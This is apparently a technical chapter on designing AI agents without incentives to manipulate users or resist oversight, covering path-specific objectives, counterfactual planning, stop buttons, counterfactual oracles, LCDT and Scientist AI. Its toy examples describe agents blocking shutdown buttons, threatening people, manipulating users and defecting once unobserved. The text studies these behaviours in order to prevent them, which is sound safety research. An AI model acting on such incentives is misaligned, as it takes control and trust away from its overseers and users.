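The PSO agent's low reward is intended, since the reward leaves out the harm to the person. In this simple case a penalty for barging would also have worked, but designers can't write a suitable penalty when the state is subtle.

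The agent is indifferent to the person's position, not protective of it, and nothing in its objective rewards pulling someone out of the river. The payoffs also include no penalty for delay, so barging first and then taking the long way scores 1, the same as taking the long way at once. An agent that broke this tie by barging would push the person in for no reason, then find the short way open. Even a small penalty for each step would prevent this.

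### Drifting tastes in a recommender

A larger test uses a simulation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Farquhar and colleagues ran a version with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the simulation picks users, and a small neural network recommends an article to each. The network receives a reward of 1 if the user clicks. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often. All users become more interested in the topics they see.

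Each network learns by gradient descent, and every 10 steps copies of the best networks replace the worst. This population-based training can favour networks whose earlier recommendations made users easier to predict, even if each network learns only from immediate results.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate. They treated users' loyalty as robust because they considered it fair to win loyalty with a good service. They changed the score that decides which networks survive so that it used stand-in interests instead of the users' real ones. The fixed-state version used the users' initial interests, and the policy baseline used the interests users would have developed under random recommendations. In the state baseline, each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step.

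Across 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy and the change in loyalty were about the same as under ordinary training, and the extra computation added less than 15% to training time.

Users' interests still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulation makes users keener on anything they see. An accurate program speeds up the drift by showing people the same topics repeatedly, whether or not it has an incentive to change their interests. Users' interests therefore aren't stable in this simulation, and removing the incentive doesn't protect them. The rule that causes the drift is an assumption of the simulation, so the result doesn't show how quickly real readers' tastes would change. Farquhar and colleagues also couldn't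 give an oracle score, because they didn't know what would count as a good outcome for users' interests.

### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, called context swapping. They trained several learners in several copies of an environment and moved each learner to another copy at every step. If a learner's action produced a later benefit in one copy, another learner would receive it.

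The first test was a game in which an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step, so an agent that maximizes only its present reward should always defect. Agents trained by a simple policy-gradient method did so without population-based training, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of agents trained without a population, because cooperating now helped a competitor. Up to 20% cooperation remained with 10 learners and selection at every step.

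The game also shows that an agent set to value only immediate reward doesn't always behave that way. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent trained without a population kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although it gave later rewards no weight. It usually repeated its previous action, so most of its cooperative steps followed cooperation and earned an average reward close to 0, while most of its defections followed defection and averaged close to −0.5. Cooperation therefore appeared more rewarding than it was. Swapping helped here too, because a learner's previous action no longer determined the conditions it faced.

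Krueger and colleagues report that swapping didn't work in the recommender. Farquhar and colleagues explain this by comparing swapping with a policy baseline. The learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so swapping weakens its incentive to invest in that copy but doesn't remove it. The copies also drift apart. After several hundred steps, another copy's users no longer show what this copy's users would have been like if the learner had acted differently just now. A policy baseline, by contrast, starts again from the actual present state at every decision.

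In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, learners that kept swapping environments improved slowly at first and so caused less drift. But the variety eventually made them more accurate, and by the end they had caused more drift.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

Several older fixes turn out to be path-specific objectives with different stand-ins for the delicate state.

| Proposal | Delicate state | Stand-in |
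|---|---|---|
| Frozen model of a user's clicks | The user's opinions | Fixed state |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | Fixed state |
| Counterfactual reward learning | The reward function | Policy baseline |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces the score | A second, independent draw from the agent's own policy |
| Context swapping | The distribution of users | Another copy of the environment |
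| Taylor's proposal | Any chosen channel | The agent's own policy |

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses an envelope to describe two of these stand-ins, neither of which the agent can change. In the fixed version, the agent is told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago. In the counterfactual version, it is told to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on.

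The general version also drops Everitt and Hutter's assumption that the reward function can't directly affect the rest of the world. The PSO keeps the arrow from the delicate state to the robust state. Other programs might read the agent's reward function before trading with it, but the agent calculates as if they read the stand-in, so it gains nothing by changing the real one to influence them.

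Farquhar and colleagues point out that all these proposals depend on stability, which the earlier work had not acknowledged. Current-reward-function optimisation, for example, protects a reward program only if the agent is unlikely to damage it by accident.

### When influence is the job

A path-specific objective (PSO) removes helpful influence along with harmful influence. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested PSOs in two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. In one, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and either defends or retreats. The opponent sees only this choice and attacks if the defender retreats. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Always defending deceives the opponent when the defender is weak and averages 2.9 points, while honestly retreating when weak averages 2.8.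 When the path through the opponent's decision was removed from the objective, the defender learned to be honest.

In the other game, one player knows a number and sends a signal to a second player, who bets on the number. The signaller usually scores when the bet is correct, but sometimes scores more by misleading the other player. It can score only by influencing the bet, so the PSO left it with nothing to learn. A tutoring program would face the same problem if its designers treated pupils' beliefs as delicate, because its job is to change those beliefs. Shielding, a different method, did better in the game. It checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps only those that pass, so the signaller could learn to report the number truthfully. But shielding needs a definition of deception and a safe policy to start from, and Sahbane and colleagues checked every possible situation, which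 they could do only because the games were tiny.

Designers must also draw the causal graph and decide how to divide the world into variables. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) describes a method that partly helps with this. The method overrides an agent's actions during a test period and checks which of the agent's observations change. Those observations lie on a causal path from the actions, which is half of what the path test for an ICI requires. The method assumes that the causal structure stays the same during the test and that effects are large enough to detect. It is easiest to use in simulation, since overriding the actions of a physical machine requires precautions. Using it to test whether a recommender can change people's political beliefs would require trying to change those beliefs.

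The delicate state may also be hard to observe. A recommender records clicks, but a fixed-state PSO for beliefs needs some measure of what users believe now.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their recommender example, they treated loyalty as robust, so the program keeps its incentive to increase loyalty. Users could return because the service is good or because they can't break a habit, and the objective rewards both.

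## Planning in a deliberately altered model

A path-specific objective (PSO) leaves part of an action's effect out of the agent's score. Designers can get a similar result by changing the model in which the agent plans. The agent learns the most accurate model it can, its designers remove some arrows from a copy, and the agent takes the action that works best in the copy. The designers deliberately make the planning model inaccurate, whereas BoMAI's prior only selects among learned models.

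### One diagram for learning and one for planning

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, draws two diagrams for each agent. The learning diagram shows the real environment, the agent's actions and a growing record of what has happened. The planning diagram shows the model inside the agent's computer, and only this one contains the reward. At each step the agent works as follows:

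1. A learning algorithm $\mathcal{L}$ turns the record $o$ into a function $L = \mathcal{L}(o)$, which predicts how the environment responds to each action.
2. The planning model starts from the present state and uses $L$ to predict the future and a reward function to score it.
3. If a path to reward runs through something the agent should leave alone, the designers' edits delete or re-route an arrow on that path.
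4. The agent finds the best policy in the edited model and carries out its first action in the real world.
5. The real result goes into the record.

The last step keeps the learned model accurate, because the agent never learns from the edited model's predictions. Holtman judges $L$ only by how well it predicts the environment, so an agent can be excellent at learning and still, by design, miss chances to get more reward.

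The simplest edit is to limit how far ahead the agent plans. Holtman's short-time-horizon agent acts indefinitely, but its planning model ends after $N$ steps. It never gives up reward now for reward more than $N$ steps away, and a reward function that is wrong about the distant future does no immediate harm. Holtman adds that people could exploit this short-sightedness if they ever had to fight the agent. Unlike the end of the episode in BoMAI's room, which is fixed, this horizon moves forward with every step, so the agent always has $N$ steps in which an effect on the outside world could bring it reward.

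### A stop button that the plan leaves out

Holtman's emergency-stop agent has a button that makes it do nothing from then on. The stopping mechanism is part of the agent's own program, and the designers leave it out of the planning model. People can still press the button in that model, but pressing it does not stop the agent.

Suppose an agent has ten steps and can make 10 paperclips in each. It correctly predicts that people will press the button after the third step. It could spend the first step blocking access to the button.

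| Plan | Paperclips in reality | Paperclips in the planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Work from the start | 30 | 100 |
| Block the button, then work | 90 | 90 |

An agent that planned with the true figures would block the button. Holtman's agent leaves it alone because it wrongly forecasts that this will yield 100 paperclips, compared with 90 if it blocks the button. It starts work, people press the button after the third step, and it stops with 30 paperclips.

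The design also stops the agent after a fixed time, or if the total it expects in the planning model exceeds a limit, $U_{\max}$. The second rule is for an agent that suddenly becomes much more powerful. The planning model omits both rules, so the agent has no reason to avoid them.

### Direct and indirect incentives

This edit removes what Holtman calls a direct incentive, where the agent resists the button because a press stops it. Other goals can still give the agent an indirect incentive to control the button. Suppose it could double its output by threatening people to make them help. The people in the planning model believe, as real people do, that the button works, so they would respond to a threat by running to the button instead of helping. The agent therefore blocks the button before making the threat, because it expects this to produce 9 × 20 = 180 paperclips, compared with 100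 otherwise.

The path test detects this incentive because access to the button affects how people respond to threats, and their response affects the number of paperclips. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on access, even though a press no longer stops it in the model. With an expected total of 180, the agent stops before it takes the first step if the limit $U_{\max}$ is 150, but goes ahead if it is 200. Holtman advises overseers to watch for attempts to block the button, since the agent gains nothing by trying if its model predicts that they will always act first.

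Holtman's edit has a similar effect on an agent whose users can send it a new reward function through a terminal. The edit makes all future rewards depend on the present reward function, as in current-reward-function optimisation, so an agent that makes paperclips has no reason to type in one that gives higher rewards. But the agent might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent cheaper metal nearby.

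The people in this planning model also have a terminal that doesn't work. In Holtman's earlier simulations, such people physically attacked the agent because they couldn't correct it. A real agent planning with this model would then prepare for an attack that real people, with a working terminal, have no reason to make.

### Deleting other arrows

Three other proposals remove different arrows. Jessica Taylor's proposal, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, lets designers choose what the agent ignores. The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, answers questions as though nobody will read the answers. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (short for "lonely causal decision theory"), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger propose an agent that assumes it can't influence anyone's decisions.

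| Design | Deleted arrow | What the agent stops wanting | What it predicts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Button press → agent's later actions | To prevent a press so that it can keep working | That it will keep working after a press |
| Taylor's proposal | Action → chosen channel | To change the channel | That the channel's state doesn't depend on its action |
| Counterfactual oracle | Answer → readers | To make its answer come true | What happens when people read the answer |
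| LCDT | Decision → other agents' decisions | To persuade or deceive anyone | That nobody will react to what it does |

### Ignoring a channel

The channel in Taylor's proposal could be the program that computes the agent's reward, in which case the agent has no incentive to rewrite it. Taylor also gives a ten-step version of the earlier single-step shutdown button example. People press the button once the AI has made eight paperclips, unless the AI has destroyed it. The AI scores 1 for each paperclip if nobody presses the button, and 1 for each step it spends switched off if somebody does.

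One optimal policy is to make either seven or eight paperclips, with equal probability, and then shut down. The AI treats the button as having a 50% chance of being pressed whatever the AI does, so it expects a score of 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 5. It actually scores 7 when it makes seven paperclips and 2 when it makes eight, for an average of 4.5.

Another optimal policy makes seven paperclips half the time and ten the other half. When it makes ten, it produces the last two after people have pressed the button. The AI has no incentive to control the button, but it doesn't reliably obey the button. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent this and found none that was reflectively stable, meaning that an agent using the rule would not want to replace it.

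A commenter on Taylor's post raised a related problem. If a coin flip matters only because it affects the button, the agent ignores the coin too. The commenter wanted an agent that could respond to signs of an approaching shutdown and limit the damage, without trying to influence the button. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, makes the channel artificially independent of the action, but this requires a separate assumption about how likely each action is.

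### Answers that nobody reads

As described earlier, the counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when its answer stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure and write the reward as

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity it predicts, and $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, such as $-(F-o)^2$, for which the best answer is the expected value. The oracle therefore reports $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value it expects if nobody reads its answer.

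In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned a fixed amount. If people did see it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For a company whose fixed amount is 6, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing this prediction raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero during training, but its error on published ones did not.

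An oracle designed to make its published answer correct would give 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. For a warning, though, the counterfactual answer may be more useful. If the oracle predicts that a bridge will collapse, people can repair the bridge and make the prediction wrong.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. In the company example, the second oracle would predict 6, people would read the prediction, and profits would rise to 7.8, which the first oracle would then learn to predict. If people regularly read two such oracles and their erasures rarely coincided, each would learn from outcomes that the other had influenced, and both predictions would climb towards 10.5.

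The machine that scores the oracle's hidden answers also needs an outcome to measure. If people ask the oracle whether a treatment works, they must be willing to test the treatment even when nobody has read the answer.

In Holtman's version, erasures happen only in the planning model, where people always see a blank screen. Real users can read every answer, so the learning algorithm has to predict how they would respond to a blank screen without ever having observed it. Holtman suggests using data from cases where people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that gave them no more information about the current question than a blank screen would.

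### An agent that expects no reactions

An LCDT agent starts with a model in which its actions do influence other people. Before each decision, it cuts the last arrow on every path from that decision to other people's decisions and its own later ones. It then assumes that other people will respond to a fixed guess about what it will do, whatever it actually does.

Shimi and Hubinger test this on an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or deployed. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while defecting after deployment earns 4. An ordinary agent has some reason to cooperate until nobody is checking. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in impressing its overseer, so it defects immediately, and designers can find the problem during training.

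The agent also can't plan anything that depends on a person's response. Shimi and Hubinger concede that it wouldn't even ask someone to open a door. Holtman pointed out in the comments that if a person supplies the reward, all policies look equally good to the agent. An LCDT agent in BoMAI's room would therefore have no reason to print one answer rather than another.

A commenter asked what the agent would expect if it burned someone's kite. The agent's model assumes that burning the kite won't change what the owner does, so the agent may be 99% sure that the kite is gone and still 80% sure that the owner is flying it. Holtman imagined the owner miming kite-flying with a string attached to nothing. The model will still compute a score for burning the kite, but the score may be meaningless because the situation is unlike anything in the agent's experience.

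The same commenter noted that the agent could still manipulate the results of people's choices, for example by swapping the wires when someone is about to press one of two buttons. The agent might also delete itself to save disk space, since it assumes that its future self will go on as before. Hubinger replied that designers would see such behaviour in training and correct it, because the agent would have no reason to hide it.

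Shimi and Hubinger therefore propose LCDT mainly for imitation. The agent would be scored only on how well its answers match those of an idealised person who can consult simulated copies of themselves. But a good simulation of a person may itself count as an agent. The LCDT agent would then believe it couldn't influence parts of its own simulation, which would make the simulation hard to improve. Hubinger accepted this as a real concern.

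LCDT also depends on labelling every agent correctly. If the model represents a person as a collection of cells, none of which is labelled an agent, an LCDT agent can plan to deceive that person.

### Could the agent notice?

One commenter on LCDT argued that any agent able to build a causal model would realise that its planning model was missing arrows. Hubinger replied that the agent should know this, but that the knowledge wouldn't affect its choices. To stop using LCDT, the agent would have to decide to modify itself, and it would evaluate that decision using a model in which the modification doesn't affect its later actions.

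Holtman answers a similar objection, that an intelligent emergency-stop agent would remove its stopping mechanism because the mechanism limits its reward. But the reward function belongs only to the planning model, which has no such mechanism. The real machine carries out whatever action scores best in that model, however much it has learned about its own program.

This argument assumes that the learned model represents how the environment responds to every possible action. Holtman describes a faulty model that also simulates the agent's computer and lets that simulated computer, rather than the action being evaluated, control the machinery. The simulated computer's output has always matched the action taken, so the record alone can't expose the fault. Favoring simple models and taking some random actions will usually correct it.

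The emergency-stop agent could bring back the deleted arrow through a similar mistake. After a press, it sends no further commands, so its record never shows what another command would have done. A model in which the button disconnects the machinery fits that record perfectly. In that model, a press reduces the number of paperclips, so the agent again has reason to prevent it. Random actions could reveal the mistake only if the agent took them after a press, when it has stopped acting.

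An agent could also build a second agent to maximise paperclips. Holtman notes that the second agent would probably lack the stopping mechanism, because adding it wouldn't increase the number of paperclips in the planning model. The button would then stop only the first agent, and Holtman calls the general problem unsolved.

Finally, designers can delete an arrow only if they can find it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle blind to all the effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make one more likely through training.

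### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, an approach meant to avoid the problem by training a predictor that has no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety argument. The predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. Most text appears in the data as a claim that somebody made, so the predictor can treat a statement of someone's goals as evidence about that person instead of adopting the goals.

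Scientist AI omits a different arrow than the designs above do, the one from the effects of the predictor's answers back to its training. The arrow from answer to world stays in the predictor's model because the predictor is supposed to forecast the effects of its own answers correctly. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards or selects a predictor because of what its answers bring about. Later events may enter the data for a subsequent training run, but they can't affect the current one.

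For a forecast that people will read, Bengio and colleagues look for an answer $q$ that satisfies

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)).$$

Here $Q(y \mid x)$ is the predictor's probability for statement $y$ given context $x$, and $\tilde{Q}(y \mid x)$ is the published answer. The forecast must still be right after people have reacted to it. The same condition gives 10.5 in the company example, though Scientist AI applies it to probabilities.

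When a prediction can affect its own outcome, several answers may be correct. For example, if people trust a forecast of bankruptcy, both a high and a low probability could prove correct. A separate program, called the scaffold, chooses between these answers by explicit rules that people can inspect. The scaffold's choice can still determine the outcome, even though the predictor doesn't pick it.

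Removing the training signal doesn't prove that the predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues instead bound the probability that training produces a dangerous one:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective, then take the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues don't measure either number, but they argue that both should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards such errors.

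*AI Safety* (2026) says that the design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people or acquire influence, a stronger claim than this conditional result. The bound also does not cover misuse or harm from honest mistakes, and it applies only to a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that when a scaffold combines the predictor with an untrusted agent, the whole system may pursue goals even if the predictor has none.

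## Side effects that remain when the incentive is gone

A sealed room, a path-specific objective (PSO) and an altered planning model can each remove an agent's incentive to influence something, but the agent may still influence it as a side effect of actions it takes for other reasons. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy may affect a variable in the same way even if no causal path leads from that variable to the agent's utility. In that case, the agent has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the variable.

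### Posts that win on their own merits

In the invented recommender, a calm user gave calm posts 5 clicks and inflaming posts 3, and a user with inflamed opinions clicked 4 more times. The company responded by rewarding the program for the clicks a model predicted from the user's original opinion. Calm posts then earned a reward of 5 and inflaming posts 3.

Now suppose inflaming posts are more entertaining, so that even a calm user gives them 6 clicks. The redesigned program compares 6 with 5 and shows the inflaming posts. The user's opinion becomes inflamed, just as it did under the old objective, and the company gets 6 + 4 = 10 real clicks. The diagram still has no path from the posts through the new opinion to the reward, so the program has no ICI on opinion and would show the same posts to a user whose opinions never changed.

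This could easily happen in practice. Farquhar and colleagues consider a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. This overlap would also explain why an accurate program speeds up the drift in their recommender simulation. Koen Holtman added in an online discussion of the redesign that if all the available posts change people's opinions, the program will change opinions whichever ones it selects.

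Holtman also gave an example where the redesign helps. A program chooses a sequence of five posts, and after each one the user either clicks through to the next or leaves. A link to a cat post gets a click half the time. The first panda post gets a click only 40% of the time, but anyone who reads it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the others. Five panda posts therefore get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get 0.97. A program that predicts from the user's original opinion predicts only 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats. It won't sacrifice clicks now to change the user's tastes, but it may still change them if the posts it predicts will get the most clicks happen to have that effect.

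### A sword and a mace

In 2021 Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that the redesign can fail even at removing manipulation. Their example is a mobile game whose software chooses opponents for new players to maximise what those players spend. The software can match a beginner with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, attributes the loss to the weapon, and buys one.

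The designers want the software to stop manipulating players' rankings of the weapons. They tell it to predict purchases from each player's original ranking, with everything else equal.

In the first version of the example, the game has three items: a wooden spoon, a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom. New players know that the two swords are equally good and better than the spoon, but the second sword is flashier and costs more. Losing to either sword teaches beginners that swords are useful, and losing to the flashy one also makes them overrate it. When the software substitutes the original ranking, it predicts that the beginner will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the flashy opponent.

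The second version replaces the flashy sword with a Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace Of Doom. A mace handles differently from a sword, so a beginner who loses to one also starts to learn how to use it. The match now changes both the player's ranking and the player's knowledge of the game. The software is instructed to restore the ranking and leave everything else alone, so it must predict what a player would buy after learning about maces without coming to overrate them, even though it has no examples of such a player.

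With invented prices of 10 for the longsword and 25 for the mace, two ways of predicting purchases fit all the data:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's knowledge | Ranking | Observed? | Predicted from ranking | Predicted from knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | Original | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Mace | Maces | Changed | Yes | 25 | 25 |
| Mace | Maces | Original | Never | 10 | 25 |

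The redesign works if the software predicts from the ranking. But if it predicts from knowledge, which has become a proxy for the ranking, replacing the ranking has no effect, and the software keeps sending beginners to lose to the mace.

Armstrong and Gorman compare the phrase "everything else being equal" to a partial derivative, which has no meaning until someone specifies which other variables are held fixed. The designers' diagram had no node for knowledge, so they never decided whether to hold knowledge fixed.

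More data might include a few players who learn about maces and keep their original ranking, but these players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys a mace for its looks and never notices how powerful the weapons are. The software would then choose opponents for everyone based on what this artist bought.

If rankings determine purchases, the software has learned a false model, which well-chosen experiments could correct. But if knowledge determines purchases, the prediction of 25 is right, and better data would not change the software's choice. The software then makes money through a route the designers left open, and distorts the player's ranking as a side effect.

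Armstrong and Gorman expect problems whenever the protected variable and an unprotected one carry information about each other. They don't expect these problems when the counterfactual concerns a future random event that the agent's choice can't affect, such as the coin toss in Armstrong's counterfactual oracle. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues still list the use of one variable as a proxy for another as a question for future research.

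### Goals and side effects

Tom Everitt agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote that the lack of a control incentive on a variable doesn't protect it from the agent, especially when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. The concept captures the agent's instrumental goals, the things it could pursue as a means to utility. To make this clearer, Everitt and colleagues renamed it "instrumental control incentive".

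Gorman liked the new name, but Armstrong thought the problem was worse than a side effect, because when two variables share information, the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected one. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties. A beginner who overpays for a mace is no better off just because the software targeted their knowledge rather than their ranking.

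Holtman thought Armstrong and Gorman had drawn the game strangely, and redrew it as two diagrams, one for the real game and one for the model the software uses to plan. The real diagram has an explicit arrow for the link between knowledge and ranking. It also keeps a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases, because a match can affect spending in other ways, such as when an opponent steals everything the player owns and the player has to buy replacements.

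In the planning diagram, purchases depend on the original ranking, which removes the instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the ranking. Designers worried about knowledge can do the same for it, then for any further variables they split out of the direct arrow. Each step makes the software worse at maximising purchases. Holtman remarked that if designers want to go that far, it would be easier to pick opponents with a random number generator.

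The recommender's redesign is also hard to carry out, because a company can rarely tell what a user's opinions were before its program influenced them. Fitting the model to users who each saw a single post avoids the problem, but Holtman warned that it leaves much less data and may lead to much worse recommendations.

### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis, in a chapter written with Langlois, van Merwijk, Legg and Everitt, introduces the impact incentive, a concept that covers side effects. It compares what happens to a variable under the agent's best policy with what would happen under a baseline policy, whether or not the agent gains from the difference.

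The definition needs a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c$ above 0. There is an incentive to impact $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W_{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\right)\right] > c$$

for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the random inputs. (As printed, the definition covers only variables that the decision can't affect. This must be a slip, since it would exclude every impact.)

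A CID with one decision admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if the decision has a directed path to $W$ and a directed path to a utility node. If there is no path to $W$, then $W$ is the same under every policy. If there is no path to any utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact. If both paths exist, the incentive is present in a model where every variable on them copies the decision.

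An ICI on $W$ requires a single path from the decision through $W$ to the utility, whereas an impact incentive can arise when one path leads from the decision to $W$ and a separate one leads to the utility. BoMAI's diagram therefore admits an impact incentive on the outside world but no ICI. What the agent prints affects both its reward and what the operator does after leaving, as with the advice to build wind farms.

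In the recommender, take calm posts as the baseline and count any change of opinion as an impact:

| Program's reward | Calm user's clicks on inflaming posts | Extra clicks once inflamed | Posts shown | ICI on opinion? | Impact incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | 3 | 4 | Inflaming | Yes | Yes |
| Real clicks | 3 | ½ | Calm | Yes | No |
| Predicted clicks | 3 | 4 | Calm | No | No |
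| Predicted clicks | 6 | 4 | Inflaming | No | Yes |

Each incentive can occur without the other. The results also depend on the baseline. If the baseline were a program that shows inflammatory posts, every answer in the last column would reverse.

Whether an effect is instrumental can depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the agent. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example based on Q-learning, in which a program learns a score for each action and then takes the action with the highest score. If the whole program is the agent and reward is its utility, the future state of the world lies on the path from action to reward, so there is an ICI on it. If the analyst treats only the part that picks the highest score as the agent, the future state is no longer on the path, because the score depends on the present state and the action. Any influence on the future state is then a side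 effect, even though the program is the same and its effect on that state may be just as finely tuned to earning reward. The same problem arises with the actor in an actor-critic system.

### What an agent intends

An ICI also differs from an intention. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an intended outcome by asking whether the agent would still have a reason to act if that outcome were guaranteed. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. (Lawyers have a broader notion, indirect intent, that includes side effects the person was almost certain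 to cause.)

Formally, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes of a set of variables $Y$ if some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\mathcal{U}_{Y_\pi}\right]$$

and no smaller set would do. The right-hand side is the utility of the alternative if $Y$ still turned out as it does under $\pi$. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome, so that it doesn't count lucky results as intended.

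The definition builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work. In the recommender, it agrees with their test of whether the program would choose differently if its choice didn't influence opinion. In the first row of the table, the program intends to inflame the user. In the second row, it doesn't intend to keep the user calm, even though it has an ICI on opinion.

Ward and colleagues prove that the path test for intention is the same as the one for an ICI. But they normally apply it to a diagram of the agent's beliefs, because people can't intend effects they don't foresee.

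Carey's thesis calls this definition additive intent and adds a counterpart, subtractive intent. Suppose an inflamed opinion adds 4 clicks to inflaming posts and none to calm ones. The program shows inflaming posts and gets 7 clicks, while calm posts would get 5. Calm posts would still get 5 if the user were sure to become inflamed anyway, so under the definition of Ward and colleagues the program doesn't intend to change the user's opinion. Yet without that change, inflaming posts would get only 3 clicks, fewer than calm posts. Subtractive intent covers this case because it applies when the chosen policy would do no better than an alternative if it lost its influence on the variable.

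Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They applied it to earlier experiments on agents that played CoinRun, a video game with a coin to collect. One agent always trained with the coin at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin. An agent that trained with coins in many places did change course.

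The test is less reliable for language models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 probably refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous, but taken at face value, the result means that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives.

### When indifference does harm

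An agent with no stake in something has no reason to damage or protect it. If two answers would earn BoMAI the same reward, but one would lead the operator to cause a disaster after leaving, BoMAI has no reason to prefer the other. If the disastrous answer earned slightly more, BoMAI would choose it. It also has no reason of its own to check that its room is sealed. Such a check would have mattered in the 2026 tests where a misconfiguration connected models to the internet.

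Carey reviews how this affects shutdown buttons. Under a method called utility indifference, an agent receives compensation when people tell it to shut down. If it expects a utility of 100 from carrying on and 20 from stopping, the compensation is 80, so it gains nothing by preventing the instruction. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1, the agent expects 99 from repairing it and 100 from doing nothing, so it leaves the button broken. An agent that valued a working button at even 2 would repair it. Utility indifference also gives an agent no reason to make sure that people give the right instruction, or to avoid building other agents that won't shut down.

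Causal indifference, a later version, is a kind of path-specific objective because it scores the agent's plans as though the instruction were fixed from outside. The agent then prepares for every instruction it might receive and has reason to avoid building helpers that would disobey, but it still has no incentive to keep its users properly informed.

In a small game from the thesis, a chatbot's user is equally likely to benefit from the conversation or be harmed by it. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who benefits and −1 to one who is harmed, and stopping is worth 0. Users who haven't been manipulated ask the chatbot to stop if the conversation would harm them, and not otherwise. Manipulated users do the opposite. A chatbot that obeys its users without manipulating them gives them 0.5 on average. One that manipulates them and then obeys gives them −0.5, because the users who would benefit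 leave and the others stay. A chatbot that is indifferent to what its users ask has no reason to prefer the first policy to the second.

### What designers can add

Removing an incentive is enough if the variable is stable, meaning unlikely to be harmed by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Requiring people to type "Delete my_repo" before erasing their files protects the files from accidents but not from an intruder, while a secret password protects them from both. A PSO suits systems that are safe from accidents but not secure against deliberate interference.

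They think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward. But anything that deliberate influence can harm must be unstable under some possible behaviour. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and designers have to test for it.

If side effects are likely, designers can penalise impact. The agent then maximises

$$U - \lambda\,\delta(w, w'),$$

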